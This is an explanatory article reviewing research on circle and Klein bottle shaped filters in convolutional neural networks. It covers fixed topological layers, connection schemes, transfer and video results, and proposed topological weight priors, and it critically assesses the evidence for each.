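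The bar's length could still roughly measure training progress without test images. But a rise in both curves does not show that a longer loop makes a network more accurate, or that the better of two finished networks will have the longer loop. Testing the second claim would require comparing many networks of the same design after the same number of updates. The link is also not universal, since in the grey CIFAR-10 networks the first-layer circle broke up early in training, presumably long before accuracy reached its final level.

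### Circle features as extra input

In another experiment, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson let the first layer learn but gave it extra input channels. They applied 64 fixed 3 x 3 slices to the patch around each pixel and supplied the 64 results alongside the pixel's brightness. On SVHN, slices from the primary circle helped most, followed by slices from the Klein bottle, and both did better than random slices. The trend was the same on MNIST, but the differences were smaller. The circle slices sped up training by a factor of 2 on MNIST and 3.5 on SVHN.

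The published curves measure training in updates, so they don't show that each update takes more computation with the extra channels. The first layer's 64 filters have 65 input channels, so they contain 37,440 weights instead of 576.

The network could easily compute nearly all the information in the 64 circle outputs itself. Each K(θ) is a weighted sum of K and K′, so all 64 outputs at a pixel depend on two numbers, the slopes in brightness across and down the patch. The extra channels mainly change how fast the network learns to use these slopes.

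We can estimate this effect for plain gradient descent. If the fixed slices have length 1, the extra learning speed for a pattern is the sum of its squared correlations with them. For K and 64 evenly spaced edges, this sum is 32. The Klein bottle's slices spread the same total of 64 over five independent patterns (two for edges and three for lines), and random slices spread it over all nine:

| Extra slices | Independent patterns | Average extra learning speed per pattern |
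|---|---|---|
| Primary circle | 2 | 32 |
| Klein bottle | 5 | 12.8 |
| Random | 9 | 7.1 |

The ranking matches the experiment, although the exact numbers don't carry over because these networks used Adam, an optimiser that rescales every update. But the calculation gives the same value of 32 for 32 copies each of K and K′, which form two clumps and no circle. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that edges are useful early in training, but hardly any evidence about their topology.

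### Layers with fixed filters

Love, Filippenko, Carlsson and a colleague (2023) developed two kinds of layer from these shapes in *Topological Convolutional Layers for Deep Learning*.

The first kind of layer has fixed filters, so training adjusts only the later layers. To build the filters, one chooses evenly spaced angles on the circle, or pairs of angles on the Klein bottle, and uses the formula for edges and lines to draw each pattern on a square. Dividing the square into nine cells and integrating the pattern over each gives the filter's nine weights.

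For a vertical edge, the columns are −0.30, 0 and 0.30, which is a scaled-down K. For a light vertical line, they are 0.02, 0.41 and 0.02. The line filter's weights do not add up to zero, and it responds slightly more to a uniformly bright patch (1.33) than to a light line on a black background (1.23). It acts more like a short vertical blur than a line detector, although later layers could find lines by subtracting neighbouring outputs. Blurring also suppresses noise, which could be an ordinary explanation for some of the benefits of these layers.

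### Layers that connect only similar channels

In the second kind of layer, the weights can learn, but many connections between channels are missing. Each input and output channel gets a position on the circle or the Klein bottle. The layer keeps the kernel slice from channel a to channel b only if their positions are within a chosen distance, and fixes all other slices at zero. Distance on the circle is the angle between the positions. On the Klein bottle, it measures how much the two patterns differ over the square:

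$$d(a,b)=\left(\int_{-1}^{1}\int_{-1}^{1}\big(F_a(x,y)-F_b(x,y)\big)^2\,dx\,dy\right)^{1/2}.$$

For example, take 64 input and 64 output channels, spaced 5.625 degrees apart on the circle, with a limit of 45 degrees. Each filter keeps 17 of its 64 slices, so the layer has 1,088 slices instead of 4,096.

If the layer below has fixed circle filters, an input channel's position is the angle of the edge it detects. An output channel at 0 degrees can combine edges between −45 and 45 degrees. That range is enough to detect a gentle curve but not a thin bar, whose two sides are edges 180 degrees apart. A second layer of this kind would extend the range to 90 degrees in either direction, much as stacking ordinary layers enlarges the receptive field.

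This design imposes an order on whole filters beyond the first layer, because it determines which channels each filter can use as input. The circles of kernel slices in VGG16 provide no evidence for such an order. InceptionV1's curve neurons do have an order of this type, but it differs from the design's because they have strong negative weights from earlier curve neurons with the opposite orientation, which a 45-degree limit would remove.

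To test whether the arrangement of connections matters, Love and colleagues trained ten networks with fixed Klein bottle filters followed by a layer with Klein bottle connections, and ten with the same number of connections placed at random. On CIFAR-10, both kinds learned, but the networks with Klein bottle connections learned faster and more reliably.

This is the most direct evidence that the geometry helps, because the two groups had the same first layer and the same number of connections. The measured benefit could still be too large if shuffling left some channels with very few connections. The channels' positions were also chosen in advance, so the result does not show that an ordinary layer would learn this arrangement.

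### Results on images

Love and colleagues tested how well networks trained on one data set classified images from another. They compared ordinary networks with topological ones, which combined fixed Klein bottle filters and Klein bottle connections. All had two convolutional layers with 64 filters each. When trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, the topological networks scored 30% and the ordinary ones 10%. When trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, the topological networks scored over 60%. They also transferred better than the ordinary networks between two collections of cat and dog photographs, but by a smaller margin.

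The 30% is close to the 28% that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson got by fixing only the first layer to a circle. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the geometry of the second layer did little to improve transfer.

Love and colleagues also trained their networks very briefly, for 3,500 updates (five passes through 70,000 MNIST images in batches of 100), compared with 40,000 in the earlier study. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so a weight could move by only about 0.035 in total. Depending on how the weights were initialised, the ordinary first layer may have stayed close to its random starting filters.

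The short training does not explain the transfer result, because Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's ordinary network scored only 11% after much longer training. It matters more for the claim that topological networks learn faster. The experiments on learning speed used a learning rate ten times higher but only one pass through the images, so the weights could not move much further. The topological networks started with good filters, which gave them a clear head start. Their advantage was larger on SVHN and on USPS, a set of low-resolution handwritten digits, than on MNIST.

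Love and colleagues also added noise to MNIST, with a different average brightness and spread for each digit. They describe this noise as deliberately pathological. An ordinary network trained on these images can use the noise to identify the digit, so its accuracy drops when the noise is removed. The topological networks did much better over a wide range of noise levels, including when the noise appeared only in the test images. Love and colleagues attribute this to smoothing by the fixed filters. A simpler explanation for circle filters is that adding the same brightness to all nine pixels does not change an edge filter's output.

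They also replaced the Klein bottle filters with 16 Gabor filters, which belong to a larger family of striped patterns often used in image analysis. The Klein bottle filters did as well or better on all five data sets, but the Gabor filters were a weak alternative. With the published settings, all 16 are diagonal and only eight are distinct, because turning a filter by 180 degrees and reversing its phase gives the same filter. If such a limited set can sometimes match the Klein bottle filters, the exact family probably does not matter very much.

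Love and colleagues describe both kinds of layer as a strict form of regularisation, a restriction that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Regularisation alone could explain most of the results, without any special role for topology. The main evidence against a purely generic effect is that shuffled connections, which restrict the network just as severely but in random places, worked less well.

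### Moving patterns for video

To extend the fixed filters to video, Love and colleagues relied on mathematical reasoning instead of first looking for shapes in video patches. Each filter is a short clip of a Klein bottle pattern, which can also shift by a distance r across its stripes. At time t, the clip shows the pattern with settings

$$(\theta_1+tu,\ \theta_2+tv,\ r+tw),$$

where u, v and w are speeds. For example, u = 1 with the other speeds at zero makes the pattern rotate. The six numbers give too many combinations, since even a coarse grid would have 4² × 3⁴ = 1,296 filters. Love and colleagues therefore kept five families of patterns that stand still, slide in either direction or rotate in either direction.

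They used these filters as the first layer of a 12-layer ResNet and kept the other layers ordinary. On UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 human activities, this network reached 70% accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 55% for an ordinary ResNet. (Carlsson's forum post *Improving CNNs with Klein Networks* gives about 52% for the ordinary network.) This is a large improvement on a harder task than reading digits. However, they didn't compare these filters with other fixed motion filters, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the Klein bottle.

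The evidence for transfer between video collections is much weaker. When networks trained on the KTH collection were tested on three activities from the Weizmann collection, they scored about 65% with the topological layer and 52% without it. But the test had only 29 videos, so the difference was about four videos, which could easily be due to chance.

### Deeper and larger networks

None of these experiments shows that deep layers learn a Klein bottle on their own. The image networks had only two convolutional layers, and the video network had the geometry only in its first layer. A better test would put an ordinary second layer on top of fixed circle filters, train it, and check whether its strongest slices connect channels with similar angles. Repeating this for a third and fourth layer would show whether any such pattern continues in deeper layers.

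Larger networks provide some evidence, but not for the complete topological design. *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors* (Beketov and Snopov, 2026) cites earlier work in which choosing filters from the Gabor family helped versions of VGG and ResNet reach the same accuracy sooner. Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with eight frozen patterns, and it did about as well on ImageNet as with normal training. Built-in filters may be most useful when data or training time is limited, but these networks differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

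Love and colleagues also argue that their networks are easier to interpret, because each fixed filter has a clear visual meaning. This is true, but the first layer was already the easiest to interpret. In the second layer, a channel's position shows which edges it can combine, but not what it detects. A commenter on *Improving CNNs with Klein Networks* objected that the work seemed to accelerate AI capabilities instead of advancing safety or interpretability. Carlsson replied that it might accelerate some things, but that using "understood" features would also help people guide and control these systems.

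### Topological weight priors

Fixed filters cannot adapt if the chosen shape is wrong for a layer. Beketov and Snopov propose a more flexible approach based on Bayesian learning, which treats weights as uncertain. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and updates it with data:

$$p(\text{weights}\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ p(\text{data}\mid\text{weights})\;p(\text{weights}).$$

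A topological weight prior would give high probability to filters on a known shape, such as the Klein bottle. It would also need to give some probability to filters near that shape, because otherwise the network could only use filters on the shape, however much data there was.

Beketov and Snopov want to learn this prior with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a few coordinates and can generate new examples from them. These coordinates normally lie in a flat space. To put them on a Klein bottle, they sample a point in the plane and fold the plane onto a unit square. They first subtract whole multiples of 2 from x and of 1 from y, so that x lies between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. If x is then at least 1, they subtract 1 from it and replace y with 1 − y. For example, the point (1.3, 0.2) lands on (0.3, 0.8). Except at the seams, folding only shifts or flips small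 regions, so ordinary gradient-based training still works.

Training must also keep the distribution of coordinates for each image close to the prior. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the paper proves that it is never larger between the distributions on the Klein bottle than between the original distributions in the plane. The divergence in the plane has a simple formula for Gaussian distributions, so the model can use it as an upper bound.

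To check the target shape, they computed barcodes for 500 ideal 3 x 3 filters sampled from the Klein bottle formula. These matched the Klein bottle's Betti numbers modulo 2 and modulo 3. Training the autoencoder on the filters was "not so easy" with shallow networks, so they used 100,000 artificial images of circles instead, drawn on a square whose sides join like those of a Klein bottle. The model reconstructed these images better than one with torus coordinates but worse than one with ordinary flat coordinates, and the barcodes of its output suggested a Klein bottle.

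Beketov and Snopov suggest weight priors for convolutional networks as a future application but have not tested them. A network with such a prior could be more informative than one with frozen filters, because researchers could compare how far the filters in each layer move away from the Klein bottle during training.
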